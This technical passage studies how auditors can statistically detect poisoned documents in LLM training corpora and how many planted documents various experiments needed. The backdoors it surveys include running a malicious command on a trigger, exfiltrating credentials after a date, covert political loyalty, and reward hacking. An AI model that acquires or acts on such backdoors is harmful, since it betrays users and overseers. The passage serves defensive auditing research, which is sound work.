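The pair test depends on only two documents, whereas a test based on the covariance matrix uses all of them. This matrix records how the coordinates vary together. Its leading eigenvector is the direction in which the documents vary most, and its leading eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. Four steps give the number of planted documents needed to make their direction detectable.

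1. Along the planted direction, the noise contributes a variance of 1 and the shifted documents add *k*Δ²/*n*. Call the total *ℓ*. In every other direction the true variance is 1.
2. The auditor picks the direction with the highest variance in the data. With 1,000 dimensions to choose from, noise alone produces a leading eigenvalue of about (1 + √(*d*/*n*))², or 1.064.
3. By chance, the planted direction is slightly correlated with the others. The leading eigenvector tilts to take advantage of this, which raises the variance along it to *ℓ* + (*d*/*n*)*ℓ*/(*ℓ* − 1).
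4. As *ℓ* increases from 1, this expression first falls and then rises. Its minimum is at *ℓ* = 1 + √(*d*/*n*), where it equals the noise value from step 2. The planted direction produces a separate eigenvalue only when *ℓ* is beyond this point, so *k*Δ²/*n* must exceed √(*d*/*n*).

Rearranging gives *k* > √(*nd*)/Δ². Here √(*nd*) is 31,623, so at Δ = 10 the threshold is 316 documents. The threshold grows with the square root of the corpus size, so it would be 1,000 for a corpus of ten million documents.

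Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that the change is abrupt for complex-valued Gaussian data. Below the critical value, the largest eigenvalue has the same limiting distribution as it would for pure noise. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, established the same threshold for real-valued data, whether or not it is Gaussian. In one of their simulations, with 2,000 samples of 1,000 variables, two directions had true variances of 3 and 4. The predicted eigenvalues were 3.75 and 4.67, and the simulated ones were 3.78 and 4.59.

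A rough calculation that allows for chance variation in the eigenvalues raises the requirement from 316 documents to about 380 for an 80 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

Once the planted direction is detectable, it also helps identify the documents. In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) derive the same threshold for a fixed shift added to noise, and calculate how closely the leading eigenvector matches the true direction. With 400 planted documents, the squared cosine of the angle between the eigenvector and the true direction is 0.37. Scoring each document along the eigenvector then gives a *μ* of about 6, enough to find most of the group. With 1,000 planted documents, *μ* is about 9.4. An auditor who scores documents one at a time can detect a group long before being able to list its members,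 but using the shared direction makes both possible at nearly the same point.

An auditor who knows where clean documents are centred can more simply add up all the vectors and check whether the sum is too long. Arias-Castro and colleagues call this the squared-sum test. It requires *k* to be well above √*n* × *d*^(1/4)/Δ, which is 562 at Δ = 10, so there it is worse than the leading direction.

### Scanning all subsets

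In the most sensitive of these tests, the auditor scores every possible group of *k* documents by adding up their vectors, squaring the length of the sum and dividing by *k*. The score averages 1,000 for ten clean documents. For ten planted ones, the shifts reinforce each other and add *k*Δ², so the score averages about 2,000. The chance that ten given clean documents reach 2,000 is below one in 10⁶⁶. A million documents contain about 3 × 10⁵³ groups of ten, so almost certainly no clean group reaches 2,000, although the highest clean score will be within 10 per cent of it.

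Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2009), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, give a formula that leads to almost the same answer. They attach a score to each pair of items, with mean *μ* for pairs inside a hidden group of *k* and 0 for all others. A scan over groups has a total error rate of at most 10 per cent when *μ* is at least

2√(log(e*n*/*k*)/(*k* − 1)) + 4√(log 20/(*k*(*k* − 1))).

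For ten documents in a million, this is 3.09. In the example, the inner products of planted pairs average 3.16 standard deviations above zero, which is just enough. The comparison is approximate because Addario-Berry and colleagues assume independent pair scores, and inner products that share a document are not quite independent.

The gain depends on having information about pairs. When each document has only one score, the best group of *k* is the *k* highest scores, so scanning all groups adds nothing. *Detection of correlations* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2011) shows that resemblance in a single coordinate is of little use. If *k* is well below √*n*, the correlation must be very close to 1 to be detectable. Their later paper on repeated measurements shows that even two correlated documents can be detectable once the number of coordinates reaches a sufficiently large multiple of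 log *n* (about 14 for a million documents).

The table gives rough estimates of how many planted documents each test needs, again for 80 per cent detection at a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

| Test | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all vectors | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| Highest pair | 200,000 | 250 |
| Leading direction | 1,500 | 380 |
| All subsets | 350 | 9 |

Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that when few documents are planted, no test can do much better than the scan. In this case, the scan needs on the order of *d* log *n*/Δ⁴ planted documents, so the number hardly depends on the size of the corpus.

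### What a computer can find

The scan is infeasible because a machine testing 10¹⁸ groups a second would need more than 10²⁷ years to check every group of ten. Comparing all pairs takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which is routine for modern hardware, and finding the leading direction takes even fewer.

Berthet and Rigollet (2012), in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension*, give reasons to doubt that the result of the scan can be obtained without examining every group. They look for a direction of high variance that involves only *k* of the variables. If documents are the variables, those *k* are the planted group. Their optimal test takes the largest eigenvalue over all *k*-by-*k* blocks of the covariance matrix. Computing it is NP-complete in general, so a fast method for every case would also solve many other famously hard problems. They also offer a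 fast approximation, but with only ten planted documents and 1,000 coordinates, its guarantee is no better in order of magnitude than the pair test's.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and random data could be easier. The evidence about random data comes from the planted clique problem. It starts with a network of *n* points in which each pair is connected with probability 1/2. Connecting *k* chosen points to each other then plants a clique. In a network of a million points, chance produces cliques of up to about 40, so an exhaustive search would notice a planted clique of 50. All known fast algorithms need *k* to be of order √*n*, or about 1,000 in this network. Berthet and Rigollet show that a substantially better fast test for sparse principal components would also find cliques that everyone believes fast algorithms cannot find. *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for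 Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel, 2018) extended this kind of argument to planted groups much larger than √*n*, where the leading direction is the best known fast method.

The argument does not depend on the exact exponent. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan, 2019) shows that even if someone found a fast algorithm for cliques somewhat smaller than √*n*, the hardness of still smaller cliques would imply tight limits for sufficiently sparse components.

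Work published in 2025 and 2026 has not closed the gap. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) improves the algorithms for cliques of order √*n*, but reports that no polynomial-time method is known for cliques of lower order. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds public-key encryption on the assumption that finding planted cliques is hard, so a fast algorithm would break the scheme. This assumption, the planted clique conjecture, is unproved, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP.

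The change that matters most to an auditor is that small groups face a lower computational barrier to recovery. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (2025) studies data made up entirely of *K* clusters, and when low-degree tests, which compute a polynomial of limited degree in the data, can recover them. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (2026) explains that these tests match the best known fast algorithms on a broad range of problems, so their failure is strong evidence, though not proof, that a problem is hard. For clusters larger than about √*n*, low-degree tests fail below the threshold for the leading direction. For smaller clusters, the barrier drops to Δ² of order √*d*, up to logarithmic factors, and fast methods reach it.

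A group of 316 is well below √*n*, so the threshold for the leading direction isn't a limit on all fast methods. The table also shows this, with the pair test needing fewer documents than the leading direction does at Δ = 10. But the barrier at √*d* still leaves a large gap between fast methods and the scan.

*Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2024) finds no such gap when the number of points is large enough relative to both the number of dimensions and the number of clusters. That result is of little help to the auditor. A million documents may be enough relative to 1,000 dimensions but not relative to the number of clusters, which would be in the thousands if every cluster were as small as the planted one.

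### Natural clusters

All these tests check for differences between the corpus and isotropic noise, and every real corpus has them. Recipes resemble each other, and so do football reports. Baik and Silverstein list speech recognition, finance and wireless communication among the fields where a few eigenvalues commonly stand apart from the rest. Baik and colleagues mention one such case, a set of 162 recordings of men pronouncing the same speech sound, with nothing planted in it.

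A cluster therefore shows that some documents share a subject, and a large natural cluster stands out far more than a small planted one. If recipes make up 1 per cent of a million documents and lie at Δ = 10, they add 1 to the variance in their direction. A planted group of 316 documents at the same Δ adds 0.03. The auditor would find recipes, sport and legal notices long before the planted group, and may never find that group, because natural subjects could account for most of the variation in all 1,000 dimensions.

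Comparing the corpus with trusted data removes only the subjects that are equally common in both, so documents about a product launched last month will still look like a planted cluster.

Planted descriptions of an AI system will also tend to lie near ordinary writing about AI, so detection depends on their distance from that writing. The auditor can search only the writing about AI. Suppose this makes up 9.3 per cent of the corpus, the share that the blocklist used by Tice and colleagues flagged. Searching 93,000 documents instead of a million lowers the threshold for the leading direction from 316 to 96, provided that Δ remains 10. But planted documents are probably closer to other writing about AI than to unrelated text. If Δ falls to 5.5, the threshold returns to about 316, the same as for searching the full corpus.

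### Evidence that someone planted a cluster

To tell a planted cluster from a natural one, the auditor needs information that is not in the embeddings, such as where and when the documents appeared and who wrote them.

Knowing each document's source helps an auditor even before anyone has found a cluster, because it reduces the number of groups to check. Addario-Berry and colleagues show that when there are few candidate groups and each has *k* members, the *μ* required for detection is of order √(log *n*/*k*), far below the level needed when any set of *k* documents might be the planted one. Suppose a million documents come from 4,000 websites with 250 pages each, and every page on one site is planted. If the auditor averages the suspicion scores for each site, detecting the planted site 80 per cent of the time, with 5 per cent false alarms, requires a *μ* of about 0.32. Higher criticism,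 applied to the same documents without knowledge of their sources, requires 2.7.

That figure assumes that clean sites differ only by chance. But a site that reviews chatbots, for example, will score high on every page even if none of them were planted. If the true averages of clean sites vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the required *μ* rises to about 1.1.

Dates and authors define candidate groups in the same way. Writing on a natural subject usually builds up over months or years and comes from many people, whereas a contractor's batch may arrive in one week from one account. News events also produce hundreds of articles in a week, though generally from many sources. The date used should be the publication date, since a crawler may collect years of a site's pages in one day.

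Repetition is harder to interpret. Near-copies are the easiest group to detect, but the web has many innocent ones, such as syndicated news stories, software licences and cookie notices. A cluster would be odd if it repeated one specific claim in different words and contained little else, as the descriptions of Pangolin did. Three hundred independent mentions of a real chatbot would include prices, complaints and disagreements about what it does. However, advertising can be just as repetitive.

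A calculation with invented numbers shows how much evidence the auditor needs. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 natural clusters and one planted one. In 2 per cent of natural clusters and 80 per cent of planted ones, most documents come from a single source. Keeping only those clusters leaves 200 natural ones and, with 80 per cent probability, the planted one. If a shared publication week is equally informative and independent of the source, requiring both leaves four natural clusters and a 64 per cent chance that the planted one remains. In practice the two are not independent, because a company that publishes 300 help pages often publishes them together. More than four natural clusters would therefore remain.

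Some of the remaining clusters may be deliberate and legitimate. A developer's own documents about how its model should behave can share a source, a date, an author and a repeated claim. Checking whether someone authorised them requires the developer's records.

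## Training experiments: how many documents a model needs

The examples so far have mostly used 250 planted documents. That number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of 72 models with documents planted in their pretraining data. But that result concerns one simple behaviour. Other experiments have needed between 20 and tens of thousands of documents, depending on what the model had to learn, how the researchers trained it and how strictly they defined success.

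### 250 documents at every model size

The planted documents taught models to write gibberish only when a particular trigger appeared in their input, a kind of behaviour called a backdoor. The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data. The standard amount of data was 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, and ran every combination three times.

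The researchers measured the backdoor's success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the output was noticeably degraded. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the backdoor did not work. They tested no number in between, so the minimum for this behaviour is between 100 and 250.

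The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If a clean document averages 1,000 tokens, the largest corpus held about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million was planted.

In the main comparison the corpus grows with the model, so larger models might offset the dilution by learning faster. The runs with half and double the data help rule this out, because the backdoor was about equally effective across a fourfold range of clean data while the model size stayed fixed. Souly and colleagues also continued pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, Pythia, with a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted documents from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended on how many planted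 documents the model had seen and hardly at all on their share.

The spacing of the planted documents made some difference. A model learns in steps, each based on a batch of documents, and it needed more planted documents in total when a batch contained many of them. In the most extreme test, some batches consisted entirely of 1,024 planted documents, and the German backdoor became strong after four such batches, or about 4,100 documents. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate learning steps, although this test also used a very low learning rate (the size of each step). A few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus will seldom share a batch, so nearly every one will be used in a separate step.

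### Finetuning takes fewer

Souly and colleagues also finetuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a trigger followed the question. This behaviour is close to Pangolin's, but the training data demonstrated it with examples. The datasets held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-answer pairs, and in all three the success rate passed 80 per cent somewhere between 50 and 90 planted examples. That is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1 per cent of the largest.

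The learning rate affected the number of planted examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. In datasets of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut that number from 90 to 20. The number therefore depends on the training recipe, and an auditor may not know which recipe the developer will use.

The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results. With *k* planted examples among *n*, the success rate is about

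(2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*).

Each extra planted example shrinks the outer exponent by a tenth, moving the success rate closer to 1. To keep the success rate constant as *n* grows, 0.9^*k* has to shrink in proportion to 1/log(*n*/2), so *k* grows only as the logarithm of a logarithm. For an 80 per cent success rate, the formula gives 32 examples when *n* is 1,000, 37 when *n* is 100,000 and 40 when *n* is ten million. The first two values are lower than the 50 to 90 examples the researchers report, so the formula is a better guide to how slowly the number grows than to the number itself. The researchers also warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula, and ten million is a hundred times the largest *n* they tested.

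They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, which they finetuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The order of the data also mattered. When all the planted examples came first, later clean examples weakened the behaviour, and 100,000 of them removed it almost completely. When all the planted examples came last, 100 worked well but 20 did not. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which 100 finetuning examples were enough to make the T5 model treat chosen phrases as negative.

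All these counts describe a model soon after it was trained on the planted documents, but developers usually train a model further. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on at least 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the attack's success rate fell below 30 per cent. With Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it nearly to zero. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the behaviour could only choose such examples by luck.

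### Descriptions: rewording and variety

In every experiment above, the planted documents demonstrated the behaviour. Descriptions have needed more variety, and in most studies far more documents.

Rewording raised accuracy on the fictitious chatbots to 17 per cent, while identical copies had no clear effect. Berglund and colleagues also tried mixtures of rewordings and copies, keeping the total number of documents fixed. Accuracy was already well above the 2 per cent baseline when one document in ten was a rewording, or about 30 of the 300 for each description. Varied wording therefore seems to matter more than repetition, and removing exact duplicates from a corpus would do little to stop a model from learning a description. Accuracy also rose with model size in both model families they tested, so a current model may need fewer documents than these models did in 2023.

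Synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true, uses many more documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested 24 false claims, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, implanting one at a time. For each claim, they used 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in answer to unrelated questions. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides answering questions about cakes, the model had to do tasks such as writing software for an oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

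The method often produced beliefs that the model applied in such tasks and defended in an argument. Slocum and colleagues compared the generated documents with rewordings of a single account of the claim, and concluded that variety was a main reason the documents worked. The claim's plausibility also mattered. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

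Work from 2026 uses similar amounts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B on one false claim each, with 10,000 documents per claim. Their main method instead trains a single model on up to 10,000 claims, with 200 to 500 documents each, and places the relevant claim in the prompt before every document. They then test the model on new claims that appear only in the prompt. The 200 to 500 documents help to teach the model a general habit of accepting claims in the prompt, so they do not show how many documents a model needs to learn one claim from the training data. Teaching this habit also took many documents. On simple questions, the model acted on a new claim without citing the prompt 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims (20,000 to 50,000 documents) and 86 per cent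 after 10,000 claims.

Researchers chose all these numbers, and those who want a model to hold a belief strongly have little reason to use fewer documents. The experiments show that 10,000 documents can be enough, but not that 1,000 would be too few. Most of the claims are also about the outside world, whereas a behaviour description has to change how the model itself acts.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used documents that come closer to a behaviour description. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that present reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. Models that learn to reward hack often become misaligned in other ways, and the researchers hoped that a model that considered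 it acceptable might not. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could cheat on. It became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

Training on 56,000 documents was enough to change what the model said, but not to produce the intended effect on what it learned next. In a control experiment, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat then expressed those views, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association much more predictably than they can override an old one. If so, the number of documents needed may vary even for one kind of document, because it depends on what the model has already learned.

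### Descriptions and demonstrations after later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions and demonstrations directly in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was planted. The backdoor was a rule to run one fixed, malicious command when a trigger appeared. The descriptions stated this rule in ordinary prose, and the demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant followed it. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, using only clean data, in three stages: finetuning on more than 140,000 examples, training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

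They used two triggers, a file path containing a company's name and a string of rare characters. Each prompt got 32 attempts, and it counted as a success if the command appeared in any of them. These are the success rates after all the training, averaged over three runs:

| Model size | File path, descriptions | File path, demonstrations | Rare characters, descriptions | Rare characters, demonstrations |
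|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Allowing 32 attempts raises the backdoor's measured success rate, but the gap between descriptions and demonstrations remains with a single attempt. With the file path, the largest model then ran the command 50.9 per cent of the time if it had learned from descriptions and 0.1 per cent if it had learned from demonstrations. Models trained without planted documents never produced the command.

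Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which later conversations overwrite, while descriptions teach something more like a belief, which nothing in the later training corrects. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. Right after pretraining on demonstrations, the largest model scored 0.0 per cent with the file path, so there was no visible behaviour for later training to erase, and the demonstrations may never have taught the model much. With descriptions, it averaged 30.2 per cent at the same stage, though the three runs ranged from 1.3 to 85.0 per cent. It reached 92.0 per cent only after finetuning had taught it the format of a conversation. The descriptions also came in a wider range of styles, and the studies of descriptions above suggest that variety helps.

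The planted 0.1 per cent is a very large number of documents. The paper equates 0.01 per cent of the corpus with 50,000 descriptions and 0.0005 per cent with 2,500, so 0.1 per cent is about 500,000. The researchers tried smaller numbers too, mostly with the rare characters. All but the first two rows here are single runs, and some of the smaller models trained on smaller corpora:

| Descriptions | Model size | Corpus, in tokens | Share of tokens | Success after all training |
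|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| about 500,000 | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.003% | 0.1% |
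| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0003% | 0.0% |

Success does not rise steadily with the number of documents. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate with 50,000 descriptions was five times its average with 500,000, and its best run with 500,000 reached only 9.4 per cent. Chance differences between runs are evidently large, and the smaller corpus may also have helped, so this table does not give a reliable threshold for the number of documents needed.

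Training on 2,500 documents had a real but very weak effect. The model produced the command for 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4 per cent), each tried 32 times, and in about 22 of the 32,000 replies. It never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so it had learned something from the documents. With the file path as trigger, 2,500 descriptions had no effect on the two smaller models by the end of training, and nobody tried that number on the largest.

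The success rate was zero in all five runs with 250 descriptions. This is compatible with the 250-document result of Souly and colleagues, because the behaviour was different and the models went through much more training before the test. The descriptions were also shorter, averaging about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier experiment. Matching that total would take about 2,100 descriptions.

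### When a few hundred are not enough

Some finetuning experiments with demonstrations have also needed many more than 90 examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to send out a user's credentials alongside its normal work once the date reached a chosen year. They finetuned Qwen3-4B 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 planted examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 per cent of prompts with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples met this standard, and success became common only with about 1,000 or more.

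Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of planted and clean examples ended with success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent, although they fitted the training data almost equally well. The run at 23 per cent would also have counted as learning under a looser standard, so some of the difference from the earlier finetuning results may come from how learning was defined. The model and the training recipe also differed, and in GPT-3.5-turbo, changing the learning rate alone changed the number of planted examples needed more than fourfold.

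Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, provide better evidence that complex behaviours need more data, because they trained a simple and a complex behaviour with the same setup. The simple one was to reply to a fixed trigger sentence with a fixed statement. Qwen-2.5-7B learned this abruptly, between 640 and 832 training samples, and gave the statement every time by 896. At around 1,024 samples, it also gave the statement in reply to 21 per cent of prompts without the trigger, but this fell to 1 per cent by 16,000.

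The complex behaviour was to encourage users with extreme views towards harmful acts that would benefit one particular politician, and to behave normally with everyone else. It had no fixed trigger or reply. Models of three sizes, trained with a file of 60,237 conversations, showed the behaviour in about 70 per cent of the test conversations meant to elicit it.

The ratio of 60,000 to 900 overstates the difference somewhat. The larger file included many conversations that taught the model when not to act, in which the assistant refused because the situation was wrong or the politician was someone else. A version trained without them showed the behaviour slightly more often, 77 per cent of the time, but also showed it in 22 per cent of conversations where the user's views did not call for it and 19 per cent of those involving the wrong politician. An attacker who did not care about such mistakes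 could leave those conversations out. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the number of documents needed for a fixed trigger is a poor guide to the number needed for a behaviour that requires judgement.

The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, clean data, trigger and number of examples fixed, and found that success rates ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending on which examples they used.

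### Count, share and dilution

Although these studies found different numbers of documents to be enough, most found that the share of the data matters much less. Pallakonda and colleagues found no steady trend when they grouped their runs by share, and 750 planted examples were too few even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Lamerton and Roger tested their complex behaviour with planted conversations making up 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent of the training data, while keeping the total number shown to the model, counting repeats, at about 48,000. The behaviour appeared in 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 per cent of test conversations respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance.

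A plausible reason is that clean documents seldom contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to strengthen or weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour. If so, the result may not hold for every description. When a description is about how AI assistants behave in general, other text about AI assistants can weaken its effect, and a larger corpus contains more of that text. No other text describes an invented chatbot, which may be why accuracy fell only modestly when Berglund and colleagues mixed their descriptions of invented chatbots with web text. None of the experiments here varied the number and the share of descriptions separately over a wide range.

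*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is a clear exception. It studied a hidden preference that spreads through innocuous-looking text and found that the effect depended on the planted documents' share of the dataset, not on their number.

Clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes planted examples that have little or no effect alone but create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, a model trained only on the planted examples never answered in German. Adding clean examples to a fixed planted set strengthened the effect. When the total number of examples was fixed, the effect was strongest at an intermediate share of planted examples and almost vanished when the data was all clean or all planted.

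The paper offers a statistical explanation. If every training example has both the trigger and the planted trait, the model can learn to link the trait either to the trigger or to the type of task, and training favours the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the trait, rule out the task and leave the trigger as the explanation. Pallakonda and colleagues saw a related effect in their successful backdoors. Of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as planted ones, 31 almost never activated without the trigger, compared with 7 of the other 27.

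An auditor who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone can therefore be falsely reassured, because the batch may have no effect on its own but still change a model trained on the whole corpus.

Some training data changes a model's behaviour without describing any behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* cites a result by Betley and colleagues in which finetuning on archaic bird names led certain models to adopt a nineteenth-century persona. A search for behaviour descriptions would miss these names, however many it took to produce the effect.

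### The counts side by side

The table gives the smallest number of documents that produced each behaviour and the largest number that did not. "Worked" follows each paper's own standard, which ranges from a success rate of at least 90 per cent to any measurable effect. A dash means the experiment has no comparable figure. For the false claims and the complex loyalty in particular, the first number is only an amount that researchers used successfully, and fewer documents might also work.

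| Behaviour | Taught by | Stage | Model | Smallest count that worked | Largest that failed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Demonstrations | Pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 | 100 | Souly and colleagues |
| German after a trigger | Demonstrations | Finetuning | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 (20 at a high learning rate) | Under 50 at the usual learning rate | Souly and colleagues |
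| Fixed statement after a trigger | Demonstrations | Finetuning | Qwen-2.5-7B | 832 to 896 | 640 | Lamerton and Roger |
| Sending out credentials after a date | Demonstrations | Finetuning | Qwen3-4B | About 1,000 for frequent success | All runs below 750 | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Loyalty to a politician | Demonstrations | Finetuning | Qwen-2.5, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | 60,237, including refusals | – | Lamerton and Roger |
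| Acting as a described chatbot | Descriptions | Finetuning | GPT-3 | 300 per chatbot, about 30 of them reworded | 300 identical copies | Berglund and colleagues |
| Believing a false claim | Documents that assume the claim | Finetuning | Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | – | Sutradhar and Roger |
| Avoiding wider misalignment after learning to cheat | Descriptions | Finetuning, then reinforcement learning | Llama 3.3 70B | – | 56,000 | Jose and Stastny |
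| Running a command after a file path | Descriptions | Pretraining, tested after later training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 (92.7% success) | 250 | Hu and colleagues |
| Running a command after rare characters | Descriptions | Pretraining, tested after later training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 (1.4% success) | 250, in smaller models | Hu and colleagues |

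## Comparing the number needed for learning with the number an audit can see

In most of the training experiments, the number of planted documents that changed a model depended little on corpus size, but the number an auditor can detect depends heavily on it. The crude test from the first example, whether a screen raises more flags than it would on a clean corpus, is enough to compare the two numbers.

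### The excess-flag test

Let *h* be the hit rate of the screen and *f* its false-positive rate.

1. A clean corpus of *n* documents produces about *nf* flags. If the documents are independent and *f* is small, the standard deviation of that number is about √(*nf*).
2. The auditor raises the alarm when the number of flags is more than 1.645 standard deviations above *nf*. This happens in 5 per cent of clean corpora.
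3. The *k* planted documents add about *kh* flags.
4. To catch 80 per cent of the corpora that contain planted documents, the average number of flags must lie another 0.841 standard deviations above the alarm level.

Adding the two distances gives the condition

*kh* ≥ 2.486 √(*nf*).

The planning formula of Shihab and colleagues leads to the same condition. A flag is a score of 1 or 0, and its efficacy is about *h*/√*f*. With *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.25 per cent, the efficacy is 10, the value their formula required for 250 planted documents in a million.

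If *k* is 250 and *h* is one half, the screen flags 125 planted documents. The condition allows (125/2.486)², or about 2,500, clean flags, whatever the size of the corpus. At that limit the audit can still raise an alarm, but only one flag in 21 is correct. An auditor who wants half the flags to be correct can allow only 125 clean ones.

| Documents in the corpus | Highest false-positive rate for an alarm | Highest false-positive rate for a half-correct list |
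|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.125% |
| 1 million | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| 1 billion | 2.5 in a million | 1.25 in ten million |

If the number needed for learning stays constant, the false-positive rate has to fall in inverse proportion to *n*. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. Under that assumption, growth would favour the auditor, because the tolerable false-positive rate would rise from 0.4 per cent at 100,000 documents to 4 per cent at a million. A screen of fixed quality remains adequate as the corpus grows only if the number needed for learning grows at least as fast as √*n*.

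The largest corpus of Souly and colleagues has about 260 million documents. To detect the presence of 250 planted documents in it, a screen that catches half of the planted documents could flag at most one clean document in 100,000. Finetuning sets are much easier to audit. The same screen could flag up to about 0.3 per cent of clean examples if 90 of 100,000 examples were planted, and roughly 17 per cent if 90 of 1,000 were. Almost any screen that flagged planted descriptions noticeably more often than clean text would detect the presence of the half a million that Hu and colleagues planted.

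On a bell curve, a hit rate of one half puts the cutoff at *μ*. For 100,000, a million and a billion documents, the alarm column therefore corresponds to a *μ* of 2.0, 2.8 and 4.6, and the list column to 3.0, 3.7 and 5.2. The ten-thousandfold cut in false positives between 100,000 documents and a billion takes only a little more than a doubling of *μ* in the alarm column. At a million documents, that column's 2.8 is close to the 2.7 needed for higher criticism. The difficulty is that the scores must still follow the bell curve at a level that only a few clean documents in a million reach.

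### Ten documents and ten thousand

The answers are very different for other values of *k*, with the hit rate still at one half. The formula is inaccurate when there are few flags or when the screen flags much of the corpus, so these answers come from more exact versions of it.

| Documents in the corpus | *k* = 10, alarm | *k* = 10, half-correct list | *k* = 10,000, alarm | *k* = 10,000, half-correct list |
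|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 26 in a million | 50 in a million | 46% | 5.6% |
| 1 million | 2.6 in a million | 5 in a million | 38% | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 2.6 in a billion | 5 in a billion | 0.4% | 5 in a million |

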